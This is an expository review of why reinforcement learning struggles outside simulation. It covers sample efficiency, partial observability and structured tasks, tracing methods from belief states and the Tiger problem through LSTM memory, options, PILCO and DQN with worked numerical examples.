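# Sample efficiency and partial observability as obstacles to real-world reinforcement learning

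## What reinforcement learning assumes, and what real systems offer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and a number called the reward scores the result. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The method has produced programs that play games better than any human and controllers that let two-legged robots walk. It has spread much more slowly outside games and simulators.

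Three obstacles do much to hold reinforcement learning back from real-world use. The agent needs a great deal of experience. It usually gets incomplete information about its surroundings, so it needs a memory. And standard agents have no good way to represent a task that consists of parts, rules and stages. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine challenges, including scarce experience, incomplete information, delays, safety constraints and operators who need explanations. The list does not include tasks with parts and stages, which have mostly been studied elsewhere.

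### The learning loop

An imaginary warehouse robot receives an order for an item on one of twelve shelves. It has to find the item, scan it, fetch a box, pack the item and carry the box to the dispatch door. It picks an action ten times a second, and an order takes about five minutes. The reward is 1 for a correct delivery and 0 at every other moment.

At step $t$ the robot receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, chooses an action $a_t$, and gets a reward $r_t$ and the next observation $o_{t+1}$. These four values make up one sample. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at an order from start to end. The robot's policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions.

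The robot's objective is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent gains by reaching it sooner. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively plans, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ covers about two seconds. A five-minute order takes 3,000 steps and needs a $\gamma$ of about 0.9997.

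A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state $s$ if it follows its policy from there, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. A close relative, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Many algorithms learn these numbers one sample at a time, with an update known as temporal-difference learning:

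$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent has just reached and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the robot drives from shelf 7 to a spot with a high estimated value, the estimate for shelf 7 goes up a little. This spreads credit for a delivery back from the dispatch door one step at a time, which is one reason the method needs so many samples.

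All this presumes that there is such a thing as "the state" and that the agent has it. The standard model behind the presumption is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is a set of states and $A$ a set of actions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability of ending in $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate reward. (Many treatments, among them the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), add $\gamma$ as a fifth element.) What makes the process Markov is one equation:

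$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \ldots, s_0, a_0) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Given the current state and action, the rest of the past adds nothing to the prediction. The learning rule above relies heavily on this. A 2026 course text from McGill University explains that reinforcement learning treats decisions and values as functions of the current state alone. If two different situations share an entry in $V$, the update blends their values into a number that is right for neither.

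For the warehouse robot, a state with the Markov property would include the robot's position, which shelves it has already checked, and the stage of the order. The camera image does not reliably show any of these.

### When the state is hidden

The model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling and colleagues write as $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$. The first four elements are the same as in an MDP. $\Omega$ is the set of observations the agent can receive, and the observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The state still changes as it does in an MDP, but the agent receives observations instead of the state itself.

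Their example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike and a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. A policy that chooses actions from the latest observation alone makes the robot do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Similarly, the aisle in front of shelf 4 looks the same to the warehouse robot before and after it has checked the shelf, so a policy without memory that sends it to shelf 4 once will send it there again.

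*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) illustrates how severe the effects of partial observability can be, using a world of only two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one of two actions gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives $R$ in one state gives $-R$ in the other.

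With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that can see the state earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10. An agent that sees only the observation and always responds to it with the same action earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 at every later step, for a return of $-8$ at best. Tossing a coin at each step gives an average return of 0. Alternating the two actions gives a return of at least 8, because the agent loses at most the first step, and it requires remembering only the last action, a single bit. The gap between seeing the state and the best fixed response is $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $R$ increases. Singh and colleagues concluded that the hope of graceful degradation, in which a little hidden state reduces performance only a little, is unfounded.

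That is a worst case, and many hidden variables do less harm. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory do fairly well in many partially observable problems, although finding the best such policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. In many of the simulated tasks that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used in 2020, the agent did not receive the physics simulator's full internal state, but what it received was enough for control. Whether hidden variables matter in a given system therefore depends on whether they change which action is best.

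In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) consider almost all real systems partially observable. Sensors do not measure the wear on a motor or the build-up in a pipe, and a recommender system cannot observe its users' state of mind. Changes in these hidden variables often look like changes in the system's dynamics, as when a pump slowly loses efficiency.

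The general remedy is to let the policy depend on the history, the sequence of all past observations and actions in the episode, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. A history grows with every step, so agents compress it. The part that does so is the memory module, and in Murphy's notation it is a function that turns the old summary, the last action and the new observation into a new summary:

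$$z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The policy then acts on $z$ in place of the state. The simplest memory module keeps only the last few observations. For the warehouse robot, four camera frames cover 0.4 seconds, which is long enough to tell which way a trolley is rolling but too short to recall a shelf from two minutes ago. The belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history, is an ideal summary but very hard to compute.

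An agent has to compress its history because the number of possible histories grows so fast. At ten yes-or-no observations a second, there are $2^{30}$ possible histories after three seconds, about a billion. An agent that treated each one as a separate state would almost never see the same state twice, and could learn next to nothing from one about another. Most of the differences between histories don't matter. If the robot only has to remember which of twelve shelves it has checked, there are just 4,096 cases. But nobody tells the learner which differences matter, and theorists have since proved that in the worst case hidden state makes the number of samples needed grow exponentially.

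### Samples, computation and time

Sample efficiency is how few samples an agent needs to reach a given performance. The 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues writes it as

$$J^{\text{eff}} = \min |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad R(\text{Train}(D)) > R_{\min}$$

that is, the size of the smallest data set $D$ from which training yields a policy whose return beats a threshold. The 2020 follow-up used a different yardstick, adding up the reward the agent missed, relative to the best policy, until its learning settled. The two can disagree. Of two agents that need the same number of orders to become competent, the one that dropped fewer boxes along the way scores better on the second measure, and a warehouse owner would care about that.

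Compute efficiency, how little computation the training needs, is a separate matter. The choice of algorithm affects both:

- A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience.
- A model-based agent first learns to predict the environment, then plans or trains with the predictions.
- An on-policy algorithm learns only from samples that its current policy has just collected, and then discards them.
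- An off-policy algorithm can also learn from samples that older policies or other controllers collected, which it keeps in a store called a replay buffer.

Reusing old samples reduces the experience needed, but it usually requires many network updates per new sample, which takes time. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an off-policy algorithm with far fewer updates. It ran 1,024 simulated copies of each task at once, updated the network only twice for every 1,024 new samples, and cut the training time for humanoid walking from hours to minutes. The aim was to save time rather than samples, which were easy to generate in simulation.

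A physical robot that takes ten steps a second needs 2.8 hours to collect 100,000 samples, 28 hours to collect a million and about 3.2 years to collect a billion, with no pause for charging, repairs or putting the boxes back. Other systems are far slower. The 2019 paper mentions control steps of an hour to several months in settings such as advertising and drug therapy. By contrast, *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a robot simulator that runs on graphics processors, reports over 900,000 steps a second, including learning time, on a task of grasping and lifting an object, with 16,384 simulated copies of the task spread over eight processors.

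| Samples | Robot, 10 steps a second | System with hourly steps | Isaac Lab, 900,000 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 11 years | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 114 years | 1.1 seconds |
| 1 billion | 3.2 years | 114,000 years | 19 minutes |

The simulator's 900,000 steps a second are spread across 16,384 copies, so each copy runs at about 55 steps a second, only five or six times the real robot's pace. Nearly all of the speed comes from the number of copies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out in both papers that a real system often exists in a single copy. The simulator also slows down when the agent works from camera images, because it has to render them, so the partially observable version of a task tends to take more computation to simulate.

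Adding parallel copies speeds up training only up to a point. In *FlashRFCL* (2026), the time needed to reach an 80% success rate fell until about 1,024 copies and rose beyond that. But *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) found gains at higher counts, with 8,000 copies matching the reward of the standard set-up in much less time and with fewer breaches of the safety limits. The paper plots its learning curves against both total samples and clock time, which is useful because a method can look excellent on one and ordinary on the other.

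The warehouse can often use a simulator instead, provided it resembles the real system. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) credits parallel simulation with producing robust robot policies in minutes instead of days. But in 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cited data centre cooling plants and the handling of deformable objects as too complex to model properly. Where training continues on the real machine, the number of samples needed becomes the deciding factor. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions, which on real hardware take time, cause wear and can be unsafe. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) states that success on real robots is impossible without high sample efficiency.

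Testing a policy also takes robot time. According to *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a report on a robot-learning competition, real-robot rollouts are too costly and sparse to guide the many choices that go into a policy. For the warehouse robot, a hundred test orders take more than eight hours, and the measured success rate can still have a standard error of five percentage points. A hundred orders per policy would therefore be too few to reliably distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by three points.

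### Tasks with parts

A structured task consists of objects and the relations between them, stages in a set order, or rules that must hold along the way. An unstructured task, such as keeping a pole upright, is a single mapping from input to action. The warehouse order is structured in all three ways. It involves shelves, an item and a box, it has five stages, and the robot must scan the item before packing it.

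An MDP can describe such a task, but the plain version does so poorly because it lists every state separately. Kaelbling and colleagues name this requirement as a weakness of their own methods. With twelve positions, a checked-or-not mark for each of twelve shelves, and five stages, the list has $12 \times 2^{12} \times 5 = 245{,}760$ entries. A thirteenth shelf raises this to 532,480, and an agent that stores one value per entry starts with no knowledge of the new ones. Yet the original information fits in fourteen variables (the position, the stage and one mark per shelf), and the new shelf adds only one more. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, covers representations that exploit this by using objects, the relations between them and functions over them, so that an agent can apply what it has learned to new instances of a task.

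Rules and stages also break most algorithms' assumption that the reward depends only on the current state and action, or on the latest transition. Murphy gives a counterexample from the video game Minecraft, where a single frame may not show whether the player has carried out an instruction like "shear the sheep to obtain wool". In the warehouse, a picture of a sealed box does not show whether the robot scanned the item first. The rule concerns an earlier step, so the robot needs memory even to tell whether it has earned its reward.

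Partial observability makes the shortage of samples worse. At 3,000 steps an order, a million samples cover only 333 orders. Suppose an untrained robot has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of the five stages. It then completes a whole order once in 100,000 attempts on average, and at five minutes each, that is about 347 days of non-stop driving before the first reward. If the robot could practise each stage separately and keep what it learned, it would need on average ten tries per stage, or fifty in all, to succeed at every stage once. But to do that it has to keep track of which stage it is in, which the camera does not show. It therefore needs a memory module, which has to learn what to store from the same reward, and the robot gets no reward until it completes an order.

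## Before deep learning, 1965 to 2012

The designer of a memory module must decide what it should keep from the agent's history. Control theory has had an exact answer, the belief state, since 1965, when the Swedish engineer Karl Johan Åström analysed Markov processes whose state the controller cannot fully see. Over the following decades, researchers also found ways to split a task into parts and to learn from very few samples. These methods worked, but on small problems, and usually because a person had supplied something the agent could not learn for itself, such as a correct model or a list of subtasks.

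### Belief states and the Tiger problem

After the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$, which gives each hidden state $s$ a probability $b(s)$, into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum applies the transition function to the old belief, which gives the probability of each new state before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by $O(s',a,o)$ then gives more weight to the states that make the actual observation likely. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

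Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares in which only the third, the goal, looks different from the rest. A move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way 10% of the time, and the agent stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. From square 2 it would probably have reached the goal, so that starting point is now unlikely, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in square 4 rises to 0.74, so it has become fairly sure of its position without ever seeing the goal.

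A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history would improve the agent's prediction or raise its expected reward. The POMDP therefore becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two hidden states.

The Tiger problem, from the same paper, has two states. An agent stands in front of two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the door with the reward gives 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

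At the start the belief is 50%, and opening a door has an expected reward of −45. One sound from the left raises the belief that the tiger is on the left to 85%, which is still too low, because opening the right-hand door would bring $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ on average. A second sound from the left gives

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97$$

and opening the door is now worth 6.7. If the two sounds disagree, they cancel and the belief returns to 50%. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so the best long-run policy is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead. It takes 2.7 listens on average.

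Kaelbling and colleagues then reduce the accuracy of listening to 65%. The agent now needs a lead of five sounds, which takes about 15 listens on average.

| Lead in sounds | Belief, 85% accuracy | Expected reward for opening | Belief, 65% accuracy | Expected reward for opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 65% | −28.5 |
| 2 | 97% | 6.7 | 78% | −14.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 86% | −4.9 |
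| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 92% | 1.5 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 96% | 5.2 |

With the poorer hearing, opening a door at a lead of four would already have a small positive expected reward, but listening once more is better. The POMDP needs no special mechanism for this trade-off, since listening is an action like any other and its value comes entirely from the better decisions it allows later. A policy that acted on the most probable state would never listen.

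The solution also shows how little memory an optimal agent can need. Kaelbling and colleagues convert the Tiger policy into a small graph in which each node holds an action and each observation leads to another node. The agent only has to remember its current node. At 85% accuracy the graph amounts to a counter that runs from −2 to 2, and at 65% the counter runs from −5 to 5. There is no known way to predict the size of the graph from the size of the problem.

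### How hard exact planning is

Finding such a policy is a planning problem, because the transition and observation functions are given. The main tool comes from *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973), which showed that when a finite number of steps remain, the best achievable expected reward is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. A fixed plan specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations, and its expected reward is linear in the belief. With two hidden states, each plan's expected reward is a straight line when graphed against the belief, and the best achievable expected reward is the upper edge of all the lines.

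The difficulty is that the number of plans grows very quickly with their length. In the Tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two steps, 2,187 for three and 14.3 million for four. Most of them are not best at any belief. Only five of the two-step plans are, so an algorithm that builds three-step plans from those five has only 75 candidates to examine. The witness algorithm, which Kaelbling and colleagues introduced, avoids generating even that full set. It keeps a partial set of plans, searches for a belief at which some other plan would do better, and adds the best plan for that belief until no such belief remains. On the Tiger problem, the policy stops changing by the time plans are 56 steps long.

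Tricks of this kind cannot work on every problem unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in an ordinary MDP is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the problem's size. Planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take, and makes a fast general algorithm even less likely than for NP-complete problems. They also showed that, even after unlimited precomputation, a controller that runs with polynomial time and memory is unlikely to be able to act optimally in every case.

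Two natural ways to simplify the problem are to accept a good policy instead of the best one, or to search only among simple policies. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that the first approach has no general guarantee. For several versions of the problem, efficient algorithms either cannot come within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best policy, or can do so only if classes such as P and NP are equal. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that restricting the search to policies with a short description makes the problem easier but still leaves it hard, since it is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, a class between NP and PSPACE.

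In 1999, theorists showed that some questions about POMDPs with no limit on the number of steps are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Two such questions are whether any plan's chance of success, or any policy's discounted reward, exceeds a given threshold.

This undecidability rarely matters in practice when future rewards are discounted. With a discount factor below 1, distant rewards count for little, so planning over a long enough finite number of steps gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. In the Tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, ignoring everything after 149 steps changes the total discounted reward by less than 1. No algorithm can determine in general whether the optimum lies just above a threshold or exactly on it, but engineers rarely need to know. Without discounting, even approximating the optimum is undecidable.

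These results describe the worst case, so they do not show that any particular system is hard to plan for. The warehouse robot, if it can see clearly whether a shelf holds its item, can reduce its belief to a list of the shelves it has checked. The results also concern computation with a known model. Most lower bounds on the number of samples needed for learning came after 2016.

Most practical planners did not try to cover every belief. From the early 2000s, point-based methods planned only for a sample of the beliefs that an agent was likely to reach, with one line (or plane) for each. This made much larger problems solvable, including a game of laser tag in which one robot hunts for another. These planners still needed hand-written transition and observation functions, which nobody could write for camera images.

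### Learning what to remember

Without a model, an agent has to learn both its policy and its memory from experience. The simplest approach is to treat each observation as if it were the state and run an ordinary learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) reviewed this approach. The best-known algorithm of the period, Q-learning, stores a value for each pair of state and action and moves it towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In an MDP the values converge, given enough samples of every pair. With hidden state, convergence is no longer guaranteed. Q-learning copes well with small departures from the Markov property, but its values oscillate in some simple environments.

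The reason is a feedback loop. The value of an ambiguous observation averages the values of the hidden states that could have produced it, with weights that depend on how often the agent visits each one. When the value changes, the policy changes too, which changes the weights and therefore the value again.

In the survey's example, an agent looking for a printer passes two places that both look like "hall" but call for different actions. Without memory, its best policy there is to go east with probability about 0.6 and west with probability about 0.4, so it eventually reaches the printer by chance.

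By 1996 researchers had tried several kinds of learned memory. Some gave the agent a fixed window of recent observations, which was enough to balance a pole. Others added one or two bits of storage that the agent could write to, which the survey described as unlikely to scale. Recurrent networks trained to predict Q-values worked on simple problems but could settle on poor solutions to harder ones.

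Andrew McCallum, then a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, proposed utile suffix memory (1995), which extends the agent's memory only where doing so is useful. The method stores every sample in order and sorts the stored moments with a tree. The first level of the tree separates them by their latest observation, the next by the action before it, the next by the observation before that, and so on. Each leaf serves as a state with its own Q-values. From time to time the agent extends the tree below a leaf and keeps the new branches only if a statistical test finds that they lead to different future rewards. The agent may therefore use five steps of history in some situations and only the latest observation in others.

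Most differences between histories don't matter, so the tree records a difference only once it has turned out to affect reward. The 1996 survey reported excellent results for this method in a complex driving simulation. But the method can miss a deciding observation that lies far back with nothing informative in between. Extending the tree by a step or two then reveals no difference in reward, so the tree never grows long enough to reach that observation.

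Bram Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) introduced the T-maze, a task that isolates the need for memory. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal indicates whether the goal is to the left or the right at the far end. The agent then walks along squares that all look alike until it reaches a T-junction, where it has to turn without seeing the signal again. A policy without memory turns the right way half the time, and one stored bit is enough to do so every time. A longer corridor makes the task harder, because the learner must connect a reward at the end with something it saw at the beginning.

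Bakker's agent used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997. An ordinary recurrent network rewrites its whole state at every step, and during training the error signal tends to fade or explode as it travels back to earlier inputs. An LSTM has memory cells that keep their contents by default and learned gates that control what enters and leaves them, so the error signal can pass back through far more steps.

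The corridors ranged from 5 to 70 steps. The LSTM agent reliably solved corridors of up to about 50 steps, while a simpler recurrent network and a network with writable memory bits failed in much shorter ones. Bakker's agent also learned to balance a pole without observing velocities. Fifty steps was a long time for a learned memory in 2001, but a robot that acts ten times a second takes 50 steps in five seconds. The warehouse robot that has to recall a shelf from two minutes ago needs to remember it for 1,200 steps. The observations were also small, with a few numbers per step, and the agent had to store only one bit.

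### Subtasks, options and relations

Researchers proposed several early methods for the third obstacle, tasks with parts, and most put one learner in charge of others. The 1996 survey describes feudal Q-learning as a method in which a master learns which command to give in each state and a slave learns how to carry out each command. The slave receives a reward for obeying even a bad command. In compositional Q-learning, the agent first learns separate behaviours, each achieving one condition, and then learns when to switch between them to reach a sequence of goals. In both methods, a designer fixes the commands or subgoals in advance.

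Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) gave these ideas a common form in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They defined an option as a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The start set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the option may begin, the policy $\pi$ chooses actions while it runs, and the stopping rule $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that it ends in state $s$. In the warehouse, "fetch a box" could start wherever the robot is holding a scanned item, follow a route to the box store, and stop when the robot has a box. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, so the agent can choose between options and actions in the same way.

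Learning needs only a small change. If option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps and ends in $s'$, and $R$ is the discounted reward collected along the way, the update is

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \eta\,\big[R + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\big]$$

The factor $\gamma^k$ accounts for the time the option took. Each update moves credit back across a whole option, so a warehouse order with 3,000 steps and five stages needs five updates, while step-by-step learning needs thousands.

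Sutton and colleagues illustrated the effect with a grid of four rooms connected by narrow hallways, where each room has options for walking to its two exits. Planning with single steps spread value outwards from the goal one square per sweep. With the hallway options, two sweeps gave every square a useful value.

An option's policy and stopping rule can also depend on everything that has happened since the option began, which provides a little memory. A robot in the middle of "fetch a box" can use what it has just done, even if the camera image does not show it. But the start set and the choice among options still assume a visible state, so the framework leaves partial observability mostly unsolved. The hallway options were also written by hand, and finding good options automatically became a separate research field.

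Options divide a task over time, while relational reinforcement learning, which Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens developed around 2001, divides the description of the state into logical facts, such as "block a is on block b" or "block c is clear". It learns a decision tree whose tests use variables, so one rule can cover every clear block. An agent that had learned to stack a few blocks could apply the same tree to more blocks, which a table of states does not allow. However, the agent was given these facts and did not have to extract them from camera images.

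### Learning from seconds of data

TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program and the best-known success of the period, needed an enormous amount of experience. It learned to estimate the probability of winning from a board position by playing against itself. According to the 1996 survey, it lost to top human players by 13 points over 51 games after 300,000 training games, by 7 points over 38 games after 800,000, and by 1 point over 40 games after 1.5 million. The training took months of computer time. Backgammon also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because every game ends, so rewards arrive often, and the dice produce a wide variety of positions without deliberate exploration.

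Robots could not gather that much experience. One experiment in the survey used four mobile robots to collect small disks, and their batteries lasted less than 20 minutes. Such systems still learned because people had built a good deal of knowledge into them. The disk collectors used a few hand-chosen yes-or-no features and received extra signals for progress on each subtask, and they learned policies almost as good as a simple hand-written controller. The survey found built-in knowledge in all its practical examples, and concluded that researchers must give up *tabula rasa* techniques, which learn from a blank slate, to solve highly complex problems.

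A juggling robot that Stefan Schaal and Christopher Atkeson built in 1994 showed another way to reduce real-world practice. It had to keep a stick in the air by hitting it with two other sticks, with less than a fifth of a second for each decision. After about 40 attempts it could keep going for hundreds of hits, while a person typically needs around ten times as much practice to manage a few dozen. The robot learned a model of how the stick moves and used it between attempts to compute a better policy. Each attempt therefore improved the robot's predictions for similar situations, and the policy could use them without further real practice.

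The danger of this approach is that the policy exploits the model's mistakes. With little data the model is wrong in many places, and a policy trained inside it will drift towards those where the errors make results look better than they really would be. Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen (2011) dealt with this in *PILCO* (probabilistic inference for learning control) by using a Gaussian process as the model. This statistical method gives a prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty, which is small close to the data and large far from it.

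PILCO starts with a short trial of random actions on the real system and then repeats a cycle:

1. It fits a Gaussian process that predicts the change in the state from the current state and action.
2. From the starting position it predicts forward one step at a time, carrying the whole probability distribution along. After each step it replaces the exact distribution, which is too complicated to compute with, by a bell curve with the same mean and variance.
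3. It adds up the expected cost along the predicted path, where cost measures distance from the target.
4. It calculates how the total cost would change with each parameter of the policy, and adjusts the parameters until the cost stops falling.
5. It runs the improved policy on the real system once and adds the new data.

The uncertainty in each prediction feeds into the next, so a plan that passes through unfamiliar states produces a wide spread of outcomes, and the policy cannot rely on one prediction that happens to be favorable. In a follow-up published in 2015, Deisenroth and colleagues replaced the probabilistic model with one that made single best predictions, and the success rate on a simulated pole-balancing task fell from about 95% to zero.

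The best-known test used a real cart on a track with a pole hanging from it. The controller had to push the cart back and forth to swing the pole up, then balance it. PILCO learned this from scratch, with no demonstrations or equations of motion, in a handful of trials totalling 17.5 seconds, or 175 samples at ten decisions a second. Deisenroth and Rasmussen reported that earlier learning methods needed at least ten times as much data for the same task.

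PILCO's efficiency depended on a small, visible state. Four numbers fully describe the cart and pole: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and its rate of change. An image of them is a much worse input. Even an 84 by 84 pixel greyscale picture has 7,056 values. PILCO fits a separate Gaussian process for each value it predicts, and in step 2 it would have to track how every pixel varies with every other, which takes a table of almost 50 million entries at each predicted step.

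A Gaussian process of the kind PILCO used also measures how similar two situations are by the distance between their inputs, which is misleading for pixels. Once the pole in one image no longer overlaps the pole in another, the distance is as large for a difference of ten degrees as for ninety. A single image also doesn't show velocities, so part of the state is hidden, and PILCO had no memory to handle this.

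Gaussian processes were also hard to use with longer experience, because the computation for fitting them grows with the cube of the number of samples. Fitting an hour of data at ten samples a second would take nearly nine million times as much computation as fitting the cart-pole's 175 samples. Approximations that summarise the data with a smaller set of points reduce the computation but lose some accuracy. Later world models that learn from images used neural networks instead, whose training computation grows far more slowly with the data.

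## Deep reinforcement learning and its cost in samples, 2013 to 2021

PILCO could learn from 17.5 seconds of data because people had already reduced the state of its environment to four numbers. Deep reinforcement learning doesn't need this step because it represents the policy or the values with a neural network of many layers, which can learn directly from images. However, it needs far more data.

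The deep Q-network, or DQN, established the field of deep reinforcement learning. A team at the AI company DeepMind published a first version in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended it to 49 games for the Atari 2600 console in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

### How DQN learns

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of values. The network takes in recent screen images and outputs an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for every action the joystick allows. Training repeats five steps:

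1. The program shrinks each screen image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the latest four. These 28,224 values stand in for the state.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random.
3. The game repeats the action for four frames, and the program stores the resulting sample in a replay buffer, which holds the latest million.
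4. After every four actions, the program draws 32 samples at random from the buffer and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

$$\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big]^2$$

5. After every 10,000 of these updates, the program copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$, the weights of a second network known as the target network, which stays fixed until the next copy.

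The agent uses a replay buffer because consecutive frames are almost identical. A network trained on them in order would fit the current part of the game and lose what it had learned about other parts. Drawing samples at random from the buffer mixes old and new situations and lets the agent use each sample about eight times.

The target network interrupts a feedback loop. The first two terms in the brackets are the target, the value that the estimate should move towards, and they include an estimate of the next state's value. Neighbouring frames look alike, so an update that raises the estimate for one state tends to raise the estimate for the next, which would in turn raise the target. Holding $\theta^-$ fixed for a while breaks the loop.

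Mnih and colleagues switched off the replay buffer and the target network, separately and together, in shorter training runs. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the full method scored 317. It scored 241 without the target network, 10 without the replay buffer and 3 without either.

The stack of four frames is DQN's only memory. Because the game repeats each action, the stack covers about a quarter of a second, which is long enough to show a ball's velocity but too short to keep track of a key in another room. Few Atari games require a longer memory. A recurrent version of DQN that received one frame at a time played about as well as the original.

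The team used the same network and settings for every game. Because scores differ hugely between games, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is not the same as optimising the game's score, because large and small prizes then count equally.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. In more than half of them it reached over 75% of a professional games tester's score. DQN played each game for 50 million steps (200 million frames), about 38 days of continuous play. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had over 450 times as much experience.

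The comparison isn't quite fair to DQN. Kumaran and Hassabis note that a person playing Breakout for the first time already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, whereas DQN started every game with random weights.

### Why it needs so much experience

The network needs many samples partly because its training targets depend on its own estimates, which start out random, so early in training it learns mostly from wrong answers. The target network holds these targets fixed between copies, which also delays their correction. If the network stored each state separately, each copy to the target network would carry a reward back only one step, so a reward 100 steps ahead would take 100 copies, or 4 million steps of play, to affect the current decision. In practice, updating the estimate for one image also changes the estimates for similar images, so both rewards and errors spread back faster.

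Random exploration wastes far more samples. If the warehouse robot chose between driving forwards and backwards at random at each of an order's 3,000 steps, it would typically end up about 55 steps from where it began, a distance it could drive in under six seconds. DQN takes random actions only occasionally, so it rarely makes several moves in a row that it doesn't currently favour. If a game has 18 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and progress requires three particular moves of this kind in a row, the chance of making them on any one try is about one in six million.

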